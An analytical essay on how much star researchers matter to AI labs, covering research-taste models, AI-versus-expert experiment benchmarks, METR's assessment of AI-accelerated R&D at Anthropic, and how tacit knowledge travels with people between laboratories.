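One way to measure the importance of star researchers is to ask how many would have to quit for progress to slow by half. The answer depends on how much better the best researchers are than the rest, and on how a lab combines the judgement of all its staff.

Daniel Kokotajlo, Eli Lifland and colleagues at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, put a number on the gap between researchers in their AI Futures Model. They describe the model in *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025). Its purpose is to predict when AI will take over coding, and later research itself, at a leading AI company. It treats research as a product of two things:

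research effort = research taste × experiment throughput

Experiment throughput is roughly the number of experiments a lab runs, which depends on coding labour and compute. Research taste is how much progress the lab makes from each experiment. A lab with a taste of 2 makes as much progress from one experiment as a lab with a taste of 1 does from two. At any given moment, a lab's software improves at a speed proportional to its research effort, which is throughput multiplied by taste, so halving its taste would halve that speed.

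The forecasters assume that taste follows a lognormal distribution, in which each standard deviation above the median multiplies taste by the same factor. The median researcher has a taste of 1, and a researcher at the 99.9th percentile has a taste of 3.7. This gap is much smaller than the 22-fold difference in publications between biotechnology's stars and the average scientist. Frontier labs rarely hire weak researchers, which would partly explain why the gap is smaller.

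The evidence for these figures is thin, as the supporting survey had only 12 respondents. Their answers fit the lognormal shape, in that each step up the curve multiplied taste by about as much near the top of a group of 1,000 researchers as it did lower down. But the forecasters advise treating the survey with great skepticism, and they describe many of the model's other values as intuitive guesses.

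### How many would have to quit

What follows is a new calculation from the two taste figures, and isn't part of the forecasters' own work. The 99.9th percentile of a bell curve is 3.09 standard deviations above the median, so the standard deviation of log taste is ln(3.7) / 3.09, or about 0.42. The share of all taste that belongs to the top 1% is then:

Φ(0.42 − 2.33) = Φ(−1.90) ≈ 2.9%

Here the top 1% begins 2.33 standard deviations above the median, and Φ is the share of a bell curve below a given point.

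In the AI Futures Model, a lab's taste is the average taste of its staff. If the best ten of 1,000 researchers quit, the lab loses 2.9% of its total taste and 1% of its people, so the average falls by about 2%, equivalent to about a week of work each year. The best 820 or so would have to leave to halve the average, even if the lab could keep running as many experiments without them.

Suppose instead that the best ten decide what everyone else works on. Their average taste is 3.1. If they quit and the next ten take over, the average falls about 20%, to 2.5. Even then, about 140 of the best researchers would have to quit to halve the pace. For ten resignations to halve it, a one-in-a-thousand researcher would need roughly 45 times the taste of the median one.

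The same ten people are worth 2% or 20% of a lab's research effort, depending on how the lab pools judgement. People who think stars are decisive and people who think they are replaceable could both accept the figure of 3.7, and their real disagreement is over how judgement is pooled. The average suits a lab in which a thousand people each choose their own experiments, while the other rule suits one in which a few leaders decide what goes into the next big training run. A critic of the model objected that the very best people must add more than their share of the average, because they can set research directions. The forecasters replied that they had meant to try a different rule but ran out of time, and that doing so faithfully would require modelling how much compute each person controls.

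Frontier labs probably fall somewhere between the two. Compute is scarce enough that labs have to ration it, which favors the larger figure. But the 20% figure also depends on the lab knowing exactly who its ten best researchers are. If it picked its leaders at random from the best hundred, another ten from the same group would do just as well on average. On the other hand, the calculation leaves out what a lab loses when people who work well together are separated.

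Both figures apply only to software progress. By the estimates discussed earlier, better methods account for roughly 30–53% of the growth in effective compute, so a 20% slowdown in software progress would slow overall growth by 6–11% if the lab kept buying chips at the same rate.

The slowdown would also fade. In the AI Futures Model, software gets harder to improve as it gets better, so a lab that has fallen behind faces slightly easier problems. If the lab's research effort was growing by 50% a year, then after a permanent 20% cut to that effort, it would eventually be about six and a half months behind its old timetable and fall no further behind.

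### AI against experts at designing experiments

These losses matter only while human taste is scarce. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) compared AI models with human experts at designing experiments and interpreting the results. Its eight research tasks cover problems such as choosing training data and defending a model against malicious prompts. Jaffe and Sherburn kept the details secret so that no model could have seen the answers.

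Jaffe and Sherburn split the work between two AI systems to separate taste from coding skill. The model being tested reads the problem and describes an experiment in words. A second model, always Claude Opus 4.8, writes the code, runs it on a single Nvidia H100 chip and returns the results. The first model then designs the next experiment, and so on until it has used 40 hours of chip time or 120 hours have passed. Jaffe and Sherburn also recruited 24 human experts, who had recently worked at organisations including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Oxford. The experts had the same budgets and the same AI coder, but could not use AI to design experiments or interpret results. At least two experts attempted each task, and the best attempt became the standard for the models to beat.

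The main measure is the chip time the best expert needed to reach a given score, divided by the time the model needed to reach it. For Claude Opus 5.5, the best of the 20 models tested, the ratio was 2.3 (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37). A run cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for an expert. GPT-4, from 2023, had a ratio of 0.03.

It is less clear whether Opus 5.5 beat anyone comparable to a star researcher. There were three experts per task on average, and the best of three typical researchers would have a taste of about 1.4 on the AI Futures scale. An AI 2.3 times as good would score 3.3, just short of the one-in-a-thousand researcher. But the confidence interval runs from 1.6, which is good but ordinary, to about 6, which is better than anyone in the lab. The two scales also don't match exactly. The AI Futures Model has diminishing returns to compute, so doubling taste is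 worth more there than doubling the number of chips.

Since December 2025, the leading models have improved faster in speed than in quality. Their ratio by chip time has doubled about every three months, compared with every 14 months before. Their final scores have doubled only about every 15 months, with no sign of acceleration. So models have quickly become better at reaching a good result with less chip time, but have improved more slowly at reaching results that nobody else gets, which are usually what a star's reputation depends on.

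Jaffe and Sherburn also used an AI model to classify 540 of the models' final submissions by how far they departed from published work. None contained a component that was new to the literature, and neither did any of the experts' submissions. About 72% of the experts' submissions combined known methods, 20% followed a known recipe and 8% changed an existing component. Perhaps 40 hours on one chip isn't enough for anyone to invent much. The test therefore can't show whether people or models would be better at finding an idea like the Transformer, the kind that seems to have produced most of the measurable gains.

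The experts did have one clear advantage. The best of them first measured how much results varied when they repeated the same run, then ignored any improvement smaller than that variation. Claude Fable 5.1, another leading model, rarely repeated an experiment, so it was more likely to mistake a chance improvement for a real one.

Real research also seldom comes with a quick, reliable score. When Jaffe and Sherburn hid the scoring method on four tasks, the ratio for Claude Opus 5.0 fell from 1.12 to 0.54. Four tasks are too few for a firm conclusion, and the experts did not attempt the harder version, so their advantage may be smaller than it looks. A more important limit is that *TasteVal* gives every participant the problem, when deciding which problems are worth a lab's chips may be the most valuable thing a star does.

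### AI as a judge of research proposals

Models do much worse at judging which research to pursue. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) asked ten AI safety researchers to score research proposals written by Claude Opus 4.6. The researchers scored the proposals alone, discussed disagreements in pairs, then revised their scores. The final test has 92 pairs of proposals in which one researcher was strongly confident and scored one proposal at least two points above the other on a five-point scale. Other researchers agreed with these preferences 77% of the time. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed 60% of the time, and nearly all the others were close to the 50% expected from guessing.

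Some of that gap may be easy to close. The models focused on how well a proposal answered the question that prompted it, despite the researchers' written instructions not to. When the two proposals came from different questions, Fable 5's score rose to 69%. With so few pairs, each model's score could also be off by about ten percentage points.

Baig and colleagues report that the researchers agreed with one another only 53% of the time before the discussions. After discussion, agreement reached only 68% even among strongly confident preferences, before filtering for large score gaps. These figures cast doubt on the idea that taste is a single quantity that some people have more of. If it were, people with six months to four years of experience should agree well above chance. One AI model wrote all the proposals, so they may have been too similar in quality, and some disagreements came from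 misreading. But others were about whether a technique would work. If good researchers have different tastes, a lab might gain more from hearing several of them than from finding the one with the best taste.

*TASTE* also can't identify a star, because it treats experienced researchers' judgments as the right answers. Someone who correctly saw promise in a proposal that everyone else dismissed would lose marks, so the inventors of an unfashionable method might have scored badly before they published it.

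A study of management research suggests that models can learn this kind of judgement if they have suitable records. In *Machines acquire scientific taste from institutional traces*, Gong, Li and Zhou (2026) tested eleven frontier models on research pitches, and the models barely did better than chance. Models trained further on journals' publication decisions outperformed both the frontier models and human experts. Journal decisions are an imperfect guide to which research will turn out to be true or useful, but frontier labs have better evidence in the results of thousands of their own experiments, including the ones that failed.

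### What AI already does inside a lab

Real research lacks the clean setup of tests like these. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) provides evidence from inside a company. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, had staff at Anthropic for eleven weeks. They interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data on benchmarks, training compute, headcount and AI use, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

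METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. On Anthropic's version of an index that combines many benchmarks, progress was 1.9 times as fast, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. But Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the analysis, and falls to 1.4 when models from other companies are included.

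AI tools may already matter more to a leading lab's speed than its ten best researchers do. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause Anthropic's acceleration, and guessed that AI caused about 80% of it. If AI accounts for 80% of the extra 0.9, Anthropic without AI's help would progress at about 1.2 times its old speed instead of 1.9, a fall of 38%. That is far more than it would lose if its ten best researchers quit, even if those ten had been directing everyone else. This comparison is rough and fragile, because METR calls the 80% substantially uncertain and Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

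Those tools mostly speed up work that people direct. *Bot Mutiny* reports that METR found AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training entirely on its own, although Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life". According to the essay *Taste Is the Next Capability AI Will Crack*, Anthropic sees research taste as the one thing that still clearly belongs to humans.

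Anthropic has also reported that its staff produce about eight times as much code as they used to. Thomas Kwa of METR argued that this implies each researcher's total output has more than doubled. On one standard assumption, if coding used to take half of a researcher's time, output rises by a factor of the square root of eight, or about 2.8. This is his own opinion, and others at METR disagree. The gain could be smaller if people use the extra code for less valuable things, since being able to test every product idea in an afternoon doesn't necessarily give a researcher more good ideas.

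### Will automation lower or raise the value of top researchers?

One forecast is that AI will erode the advantage of the best researchers. In the AI Futures Model, AI replaces researchers whose taste is worse than its own, starting with the weakest. An AI with a taste of 1.5 would replace about 84% of a lab's researchers but not the stars. The one-in-a-thousand researcher has 3.7 times the taste of the median researcher, a gap of less than two doublings. AI would cover that gap in about six months at the rate *TasteVal* found since December 2025, or in a little over two years at the earlier rate. Both times are probably too short, because doubling taste in the AI Futures Model is a bigger step than doubling efficiency on *TasteVal*. Even so, models seem to be improving fast enough to cross the range of human ability quickly.

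Jaffe and Sherburn put their recent trend into the AI Futures Model, using Kokotajlo's settings. This raised from 51% to 88% the probability that better taste alone would make each doubling of research speed come faster than the last. They call this a naive extrapolation because it assumes that AI improves as quickly at choosing problems as at designing experiments. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, a commentary on METR's findings, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes an extrapolation by Benjamin Todd in which Claude leads Anthropic's internal research by mid-2027. If anything like that happens, labs will have little reason to pay a large premium for human taste.

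The opposite forecast is that a few people directing many AI systems will matter more than stars do now. Suppose a researcher spends half her time coding and half deciding what to do, and AI makes the coding eight times as fast. If each project still needs the same amount of coding and deciding, she gets through almost 1.8 times as much research and spends nearly 90% of her time on decisions. Each decision also affects more work, because AI can immediately carry it out on as many chips as the lab can spare. A bad choice of direction that once wasted a month of a small team's work could waste the output of thousands of AI agents.

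The formula for pay premiums, V × d, shows how the two forecasts fit together. Automation raises V, the value of the work that a researcher's decisions affect, but it may lower d, her advantage over the next-best choice. Suppose a star directs $10 billion of research and is 5% better than her likely replacement, which makes her worth $500 million more. If AI doubles the value of what she directs and her advantage stays the same, that difference rises to $1 billion. If AI also advises her replacement so well that her advantage shrinks to 1%, the difference is only $200 million.

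Both forecasts could come true, one after the other. In the AI Futures Model, AI automates coding first and matches the best human taste later. In between, human judgement would be the lab's scarcest resource, and the value of the people who have it could rise steeply. That value would collapse once an AI matched them. METR's findings suggest that Anthropic is already partway through this period. A rise followed by a collapse fits the view of the researchers who told Axios that their chance to earn very high pay was closing, and it would make today's bidding rational even for a lab that expects to need few researchers in a few years.

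However, AI might still fall short of the best human research taste for some time. Feedback on the choice of problems is slow and ambiguous, which makes this skill hard to train, and models' near-chance scores on *TASTE* suggest that they haven't picked it up from other training. If humans still do part of the research, they can slow down the rest. Jaffe and Sherburn also put their figures into Cunningham and colleagues' model of self-improvement. Algorithmic progress would sustain itself under most of the assumptions they considered reasonable if AI ran all the research, but under far fewer if a third of research spending still went to human researchers.

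An experiment could distinguish between the two forecasts. A lab would give the same AI systems and chips to some of its best researchers and some of its average ones, let them choose their own problems, and compare what they achieved. It would also have the AI systems work alone, and would repeat all of this with each new generation of models. The gap between the best and average researchers should widen if automation makes stars matter more, or shrink if it erodes their advantage, until a star adds nothing to what the AI does by itself. *TasteVal* can't provide this comparison yet, because its experts weren't allowed to use AI to design their experiments. Salaries are a poor substitute, because they also depend on the size of research budgets.

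## How unwritten knowledge travels with people

A lab that hires a top researcher also gets some of her previous lab's tacit knowledge, the know-how that nobody there has written down. *Tacit Knowledge, Trust and the Q of Sapphire* (Collins, 2001) credits the physical chemist Michael Polanyi with the idea that scientists have such knowledge. The usual example is riding a bicycle. Most people who can ride couldn't explain how they stay upright, so they teach children by showing them and letting them practise.

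Harry Collins, a sociologist who has studied such knowledge since the 1970s, thinks some of it may be impossible to write down even in principle. A teacher can explain in a week that a term changes sign when it moves to the other side of an equation, but nobody could list every way a mathematician may use the letter x. Other knowledge may go unwritten because its owner wants to keep it secret or doesn't realise that it matters.

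### Learning to build a laser

Collins's evidence comes from the TEA laser, a carbon dioxide laser that works at ordinary air pressure. A Canadian defence laboratory first ran one in 1968 and announced it in early 1970, when nobody else had got a gas laser to work above about half that pressure. The equipment cost £500 to £2,000, and anyone who had already built the simplest version could build another in a few days. For *The TEA Set* (Collins, 1974), he found seven British laboratories that had built TEA lasers or were trying to. He interviewed scientists at all seven and at the five North American laboratories that had helped pass the technique to Britain.

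Several of the people he spoke to had tried to build a laser from written sources alone, and none had succeeded. Those who did succeed had learned from laboratories with a working laser, through visits, telephone calls or exchanges of staff. Four of the 12 main transfers between laboratories involved someone working at the other laboratory for a long period, so a permanent hire was not essential. The people who passed on the knowledge did not need to be famous, since some were students on placements, but they did need to have built a laser. Two scientists described trying and failing to learn from someone who "had all the particulars" but had never made one.

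Visits often failed too, because the people who had built the lasers did not fully understand them. One Canadian scientist realised only from long experience that another group's success depended on the electrical properties of its transformer, which everyone had thought unimportant. A British group built what looked like an exact copy of a working laser, could not get it to run, and gave up.

Scientists also withheld information, so part of what looked like tacit knowledge was ordinary secrecy. A member of the Canadian laboratory said its articles contained enough to prove the achievement but "never enough to enable anyone else to do it". Others answered visitors' questions truthfully but volunteered nothing.

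Twelve laboratories are a small sample, and Collins says he chose a field that probably suited his argument unusually well. He mentions a British and a French laboratory that were at most six months behind the Canadians in building a more complex version, and accepts that someone could reinvent the device without reading about it. Personal contact may therefore have saved the strongest laboratories only a few months. But Western scientists took 20 years to repeat Russian measurements of how slowly vibrations die away in sapphire, and Collins attributes at least part of that delay to missing tacit knowledge.

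### Could people forget how to build the bomb?

The sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi applied the same idea to nuclear weapons in 1995. They interviewed nearly 50 current and former staff of American weapons laboratories, as they describe in a chapter of MacKenzie's *Knowing Machines*. Designers told them that a recruit needed five years to become useful and perhaps ten to train fully. The country had only about 50 to 70 good designers in the late 1980s. One designer had tried to put everything he knew into a classified textbook and found that he couldn't.

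MacKenzie and Spinardi concluded that the skill could be lost. If nobody designed a nuclear weapon for about two generations, nuclear physics textbooks would survive but the designers' judgement might not, and a country that wanted the bomb would have to reinvent it. More recently, Ritchie (2023), in *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*, included the erosion of tacit knowledge among the things that would make disarmament hard to reverse.

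One objection is that the Soviet Union, France and China all built the bomb without significant personal contact with an earlier team, and their first tests seem to have worked. MacKenzie and Spinardi reply that even copying was slow. In 1945 the physicist Klaus Fuchs gave the Soviets a detailed description of the American design. Even with that and Stalin's full support, they needed four years, slightly longer than the Americans had taken. Britain took five years, although its scientists had worked on the original and wrote a manual from memory.

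These times are weak evidence about tacit knowledge, because both countries also had to build a new industry to produce plutonium. Britain had veterans of the American project and the Soviet Union had none, yet Britain took longer, probably because its programme had fewer resources and a lower priority. MacKenzie and Spinardi acknowledge that the designers also had a reason to stress their own judgement, since many of them opposed a ban on nuclear tests and could argue that their judgement needed tests to stay reliable.

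An experiment at the Livermore weapons laboratory seems to be evidence against this. Nautilus' *How Three Students Designed an Atomic Bomb* describes how Livermore asked three young physicists with no weapons experience to design a credible bomb from unclassified information. But building a weapon takes much more than a design. The first plan for Los Alamos, where the Americans built the original bomb, allowed for 43 people including secretaries, but its technical staff grew to about 3,000, largely because the physicists had underestimated the engineering problems. MacKenzie and Spinardi concede in *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?* that a country willing to take short cuts could make a crude device fairly quickly. Missing skill therefore seems to delay a determined and well-funded group by some years without stopping it.

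### Facts, skill and knowledge of failure

A person who changes employers may bring facts that can be stated in a sentence, skills that take months of working together to teach, and knowledge of what failed.

One laboratory in Collins's study received the equations for the TEA laser's curved electrodes, along with the impression that it had to machine them very precisely, which it found impossible. Another British laboratory had filed its electrodes roughly into shape, an American one had used aluminium banister rail, and both lasers worked. The first laboratory only needed to be told that the shape did not have to be exact, and Collins estimates that cooperation would have saved perhaps six months and £2,000.

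Skill is slower to pass on. Young weapons designers learned by bringing their simulations and test results to senior designers for criticism. A company that hires one skilled person gets that person's work immediately, but the rest of the team learns the skill only if the recruit stays and has time to teach.

Knowledge of what failed saves others from spending time on the same mistakes. In 1944 Los Alamos had to abandon its plutonium gun, a bomb that would have fired one piece of plutonium into another, because plutonium from reactors would have set off the reaction too early. The Soviets knew which designs had worked, so they did not need to pursue as many in parallel. Suppose a lab has ten possible methods, exactly one of which works, and needs a month to test each. It will take 5.5 months on average to find the right one. If a new recruit knows that six of the methods fail, the average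 falls to 2.5 months.

Contracts protect facts most easily, because a secrecy agreement can specify them and a former employer can sometimes show that a rival is using them. An agreement can also cover knowledge of what failed, but breaches are much harder to detect. A researcher can say "I wouldn't bother with that" without revealing any result, and outsiders can't see that the rival skipped an experiment. Skill leaves with the researcher, so an employer can only delay its use elsewhere, through a non-compete where the law allows one.

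Facts tend to lose their value when someone publishes or rediscovers them. By 1974, for example, one article on the TEA laser gave scale drawings and manufacturers' part numbers. Skill lasts as long as people practise it and the equipment doesn't change too much. Knowledge of what failed can go out of date without anyone noticing. A method that failed on a small AI model might work on a much larger one, and a recruit who remembers only the failure could steer her new lab away from a good idea.

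### Following engineers through patents

Patents cite earlier patents on related technology, so economists use these citations to trace where ideas go. The citations are an unreliable guide, partly because patent examiners add many of them. *The Diffusion of Scientific Knowledge across Time and Space* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Sampat, 2012) cites survey evidence that only about half of citations between patents reflect a real flow of knowledge.

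Almeida and Kogut (1999), in *Localization of Knowledge and the Mobility of Engineers in Regional Networks*, tested whether citations to highly cited semiconductor patents were more local than the location of the industry would explain. They compared the citing patents with a control group from the same technical classes, and traced the inventors' careers through patent records. Citations were unusually local only in certain regions, particularly Silicon Valley. They were more likely to be local where engineers often changed jobs within the region, and less likely where many engineers moved between regions.

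Knowledge also seems to flow back to the employer that loses someone. *Should Auld Acquaintance Be Forgot?* reports that semiconductor firms that lost staff became more likely to cite the patents of the firms that hired those staff. Ajay Agrawal, Iain Cockburn and John McHale found that when inventors moved, their new patents received 50% more citations from their old location than if they had never lived there. The inventors produced this knowledge after they moved, so their old colleagues probably stayed in touch or kept following their work.

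To find out when a hire teaches a firm something new, Song, Almeida and Wu (2003), in *Learning-by-Hiring*, studied the patents of engineers who left American firms for foreign ones. Palomeras and Melero (2010), in *Markets for Inventors*, cite the study as evidence that hiring is especially useful for exploring technology far from what a firm already knows, wherever the engineer comes from. This makes sense, because a recruit who only knows what her new colleagues know has less to teach them. An earlier study by the same team, *Mobility of engineers and cross-border knowledge building* (2001), found that engineers who moved from the United States to Korea or Taiwan built on their former employers' knowledge in their later inventions. Interviews suggested that these engineers had helped both countries catch up in semiconductors.

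### Superstars who changed institution

Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Sampat used more detailed data on 9,483 elite American life scientists, of whom 2,894 moved between universities or research institutes at least 50 miles apart between 1975 and 2004. They looked at papers and patents from before each move and counted later citations from within 25 miles of the old and new workplaces.

They matched each paper by a mover to one by a scientist who stayed put, from the same journal and year and with a similar citation history. Each patent was matched to one with the same application and issue years. This produced 10,249 pairs of papers for counting citations in other papers, 2,435 pairs for counting citations in patents, and 1,417 pairs of patents. The table gives the change in yearly citations to each work after the move, relative to its match.

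| Type of citation | Near the old workplace | Near the new workplace |
|---|---|---|
| Papers citing papers | +0.026 (not significant) | +0.069 |
| Patents citing papers | −0.026 | +0.007 (not significant) |
| Patents citing patents | −0.121 | +0.041 |

An extra 0.069 citations a year per paper is only about one every 14 years, but it would come to about seven a year for a scientist with 100 earlier papers. People at the new workplace could already read these papers in journals, so the scientist's arrival must have made them more likely to notice or use the papers. Some of the extra citations may just be courtesy to a new colleague. The effect was more than three times as large for papers published from 1995 onwards as for older ones, so online access doesn't seem to have removed it, although other things also changed in those years.

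After a scientist moved, academics near the old workplace kept citing the scientist's papers, but nearby patents, most of them from companies, cited the scientist's work less. Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Sampat suggest that companies may need to talk with scientists to turn research into products, whereas other academics can work from the papers alone.

### Did the interest come before the hire?

The main objection to all these studies is that firms hire people from fields they were already entering. A company that has decided to make a new kind of chip will both recruit engineers who know about it and start citing the relevant patents, and it might have learned just as much without those engineers.

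This is less of a problem for the TEA laser, because all the British laboratories already wanted one. Contact with a successful builder helps explain which of them got one to work, although the better laboratories may also have had better connections.

Almeida and Kogut's control group deals with part of the objection. If a region's firms cite certain patents only because they specialise in that class of technology, the controls should be equally local. But the controls can't show why an engineer moved, or whether the new employer was already interested in that engineer's work.

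Song and colleagues' finding about distant technology doesn't answer the objection either, because a firm entering an unfamiliar field would naturally hire people whose expertise was far from its own. Their study of Korea and Taiwan compares knowledge flows with those expected by chance, but a firm that had already decided to imitate an American rival would both hire the rival's engineers and cite its patents.

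Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Sampat deal with the objection best. They counted citations only to work from before the move, so better equipment or colleagues at the new workplace can't have improved it. Citations in papers from near the new workplace began to rise two years before the scientist arrived, so universities were partly hiring people whose ideas already interested them. The rise then steepened, peaked two years after the move and faded slowly, which suggests that the arrival itself also had an effect.

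By the end of the study, movers' old papers had more than twice as many citations near the new workplace as the matched papers had in a randomly chosen location. Much of that gap came from earlier interest, because the movers' papers already had about 76% more citations before the move.

It is also unclear whether the scientists' departure caused the loss of patent citations near their old workplace. The decline began almost four years before they left, though the early part was small and imprecisely estimated, and their patents already had about a third fewer local citations than the matched patents. Local companies may have lost interest first, and some scientists may have left partly for that reason.

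A hire could have saved time even when a laboratory was already interested in the work. The laboratory that struggled with its electrodes had already decided to build a laser, but a recruit who had seen the banister rail could have saved it six months.

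## What AI researchers carry from one laboratory to another

A recruit can sometimes quickly pass on an algorithmic insight, such as a training recipe, to a new AI lab. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a study for the research organisation RAND, contrasts such insights with a model's weights, the learned numbers that make up the finished system. A lab can keep its weights on a few guarded servers, but an insight usually exists in several places at once. A training recipe may be in the code, in internal documents and in the heads of the people who developed it.

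Valuable insights seem no harder to pass on than minor ones. Participants in RAND's workshop said that the Transformer's core idea could leak through an overheard phone call or a conversation at a party. The RAND team lists many other examples, all now public. It does not rank them by how easily they can be passed on, but their size and dependence on working code suggest a rough order.

| Insight | What it does | What a recruit could pass on |
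|---|---|---|
| Chinchilla rule | Divides compute between a larger model and more data | The whole rule, in a sentence |
| Chain-of-thought prompting | Gets a model to write out its reasoning before it answers | The whole method, in a sentence |
| Self-attention | Lets a model weigh every word against every other | The idea, in a short talk with a specialist |
| Reinforcement learning from human feedback | Trains a model on people's preferences between answers | The idea in minutes, the working details over weeks |
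| FlashAttention | Reorganises attention so that a chip moves less data | The idea in minutes, but a specialist has to write the code |
| Large-scale data cleaning | Filters and removes duplicates from training text | Experience of what worked, since most of the method is in the code |

In the lower rows, much of the value is in code that a departing researcher can't lawfully take with her, but she can still help her new lab write its own version faster.

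In May 2025 RAND asked 20 experts which of 44 ways of obtaining insights would be feasible for attackers at five levels of ability. They considered former employees a risk even when the attacker was an amateur with a few days and $1,000 to spend. They gave the highest priority to human routes in general, including bribery, seduction and casual questioning. Most of the experts were security specialists, and only one listed AI research as an area of expertise. They were judging whether a leak was possible, so their answers are of little use for estimating how many months it would save the lab that benefited.

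Brass-Gershovich and colleagues add that former employees may not realise that something they know is a secret. How much they know depends on how freely their old lab shared its results. In one of RAND's invented scenarios, a researcher who works on training data asks a colleague about a recipe that saves a lot of compute. At a lab with no internal restrictions, the colleague pastes the full recipe into a chat channel that dozens of people can read. At a lab that shares research only with those who need it, she gets only a summary of how the recipe depends on the data, so she could not take the recipe to a rival.

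The new lab also needs enough chips, data and engineers to use what it learns from a recruit. If a lab had learned about reinforcement learning from human feedback before anyone published it, it could have improved every model it trained from then on, but it would still have had to train those models itself. The same recruit is therefore worth more to a company like Meta than to a small startup.

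### Two and a half months of foresight

Buck Shlegeris of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, has estimated the value of inside information in *How useful is the information you get* (2026), written with a colleague. He guesses that the private information that comes with a job at a frontier lab would be as useful to him as a crystal ball showing everything he will know in about 2.5 months. Lab employees he asked gave a similar median answer.

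This judgement concerns safety, not capability, because Shlegeris counted only information that would help him make AI go well. He put the most weight on how labs train models to behave, less on what unreleased models can do, and least on new algorithms. A rival lab that wanted to build a stronger model might well reverse that order. He also hears a lot from friends at several labs, so he would learn less from inside access than most outsiders would.

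His examples show that the value of a departing researcher to a rival depends on what the rival already knows. People at OpenAI and Anthropic knew the Chinchilla scaling laws before DeepMind published them, so a researcher who moved between those two companies would have added nothing on that subject, even while the laws were secret from the public. OpenAI was also secretive about using reinforcement learning to train models to reason in writing. Shlegeris has heard that the company wrongly assumed its competitors knew about this, so someone who left might have given away a major secret while thinking it was common knowledge. OpenAI's staff also learned early that scaling up reinforcement learning on tasks with many steps would not by itself bring massive gains, and knowing this could have saved a rival from an expensive disappointment.

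He suspects that labs now have fewer important secrets, partly because models that anyone can download are not far behind the best closed ones. A commenter on *How useful is the information you get* found this hard to reconcile with the many trade secrets that labs seem to have kept. Distillation from closed models might explain how the open ones stay close despite those secrets. The commenter also understood that far more knowledge flows between labs than from labs to the public. If the commenter is right, a frontier lab usually learns less from hiring a rival's researcher than a university would.

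Another commenter pointed out that running experiments at a lab teaches more than reading its results. Attempts to learn about the TEA laser from people who had never built one failed, which supports this. A recruit who ran the experiments is therefore probably worth more than a manager who read the summaries.

### What employment records show

*Understanding Interfirm AI Talent Flow Networks through Online Professional Profiles* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) used a database of about 535 million employment records to map moves by AI workers between listed companies from 2010 to 2022. It scored each company with PageRank, which gives a company a high score if it hires from other high-scoring companies. A rise of one standard deviation in that score was associated with a 2.3% higher company value the next year, after accounting for assets and the number of AI and other employees. The link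 with earnings was weaker and could be due to chance.

Li and colleagues also followed 136 companies whose scores had jumped. Those companies' value rose about 10% relative to similar companies, and the two groups had followed similar paths before the jump. But the companies with rising scores were also hiring more AI staff, and Li and colleagues accept that better business prospects could attract both researchers and investors. Their data leave out OpenAI and Anthropic, which were private throughout the period.

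*AI Spillover is Different* (Wang, Feng and Sun, 2025) examines productivity instead of company value. The economists used about 460 million American job records from 2010 to 2023 to trace where 3,502 public companies had hired their AI workers from. For each company, they calculated the average share of AI staff at the places its AI recruits came from. They estimate that this measure contributes about 0.5% to productivity. If that is an elasticity, as their equation implies, hiring from companies with twice the share of AI staff raises output by only about 0.35%. They consider this effect large because AI workers made up just 0.2% of the workforce. Relative to the number of workers, they calculate that the spillover is two to three times that of ordinary information technology.

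They report that nearly all the benefit came from hiring people from "flat" companies, which have few layers of management, or from companies that ran many quick experiments. But they measured flatness by dividing a company's number of employees by its number of management levels, and the number of levels can't exceed 12. A company with 100,000 employees and 12 levels scores over 8,000, so it counts as much flatter than a startup with 60 employees and three levels, which scores 20. The benefit may therefore come from hiring people from large companies.

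Better-run companies may be both more productive and more likely to hire from places with many AI staff. Wang and colleagues tried to rule this out by using differences in how strictly American states enforce non-compete agreements, which affect how easily people can change employers. But they weighted the states by where each company's AI recruits came from, which is partly the company's own choice. Their estimates grew with this method, and they rely only on the direction of the effect.

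Hiring from a university may bring a company much more than hiring from another AI laboratory. In preliminary results from *Elite Talent and Firm Productivity in the Age of AI*, Baviskar, Wu and colleagues (2025) found that companies became 8–13% more productive after hiring people trained by any of about 2,000 elite AI scientists. Many of these recruits went to companies outside big tech, where few colleagues would have had the same training. A researcher who moves from OpenAI to Anthropic joins people who already know most of what she knows, so these gains are a poor guide to how much she contributes.

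### What the public stops learning

How long a recruit's knowledge stays valuable depends partly on how much her old lab publishes. *The Race between Academia and Industry for AI Researchers* (Miserocchi, Noray and Wu, 2026) compares computer scientists who joined one of six large technology companies with those who took tenure-track university posts. Five years after the move, the first group's output of papers had fallen by about 57% relative to the second's, and its output of AI papers by about 46%. The paper estimates that this reduces the number of AI papers by about 1,050 a year.

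The estimate could be too high or too low, because researchers who joined companies had been publishing more and more before they moved. It is too high if they were working unusually hard to attract an offer, and too low if their output would have kept rising. Their best work may also have declined less than their total output, because they produced more highly cited papers in AI but fewer in other areas of computer science. Akcigit and colleagues found that researchers who move to industry patent more, so some of their results become public in another form.

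Companies use published papers to find people to hire. Miserocchi and colleagues compared authors whose first submission to a leading AI conference was accepted with similar authors whose submission was rejected. Acceptance raised the chance of working at one of the six companies two to three years later by 4.5 to 6.7 percentage points. Open research thus helps companies find researchers who will publish less of their work once hired. When knowledge spreads more slowly through papers, a rival gains more by hiring someone who already has it.

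### How many months a hire could bring

A recruit who brings a method to her new lab saves it the months it would have taken to get the method working without her, minus the months it takes with her help. Without her, the lab would wait at most as long as it needs to find the method itself, which is roughly her old lab's lead on that method. The wait would be shorter if the lab learned the method sooner from a paper, a rumour or another recruit.

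A single method may not move the lab's models forward by that much. If the lab's effective compute normally grows r-fold a year, a method that makes its compute g times as productive is worth this many months of ordinary progress:

m = 12 × ln g / ln r

The gain in months can't exceed the smaller of m and R − A, because without the recruit the lab would have reached the same capability through ordinary progress or when the method arrived by another route, whichever came first.

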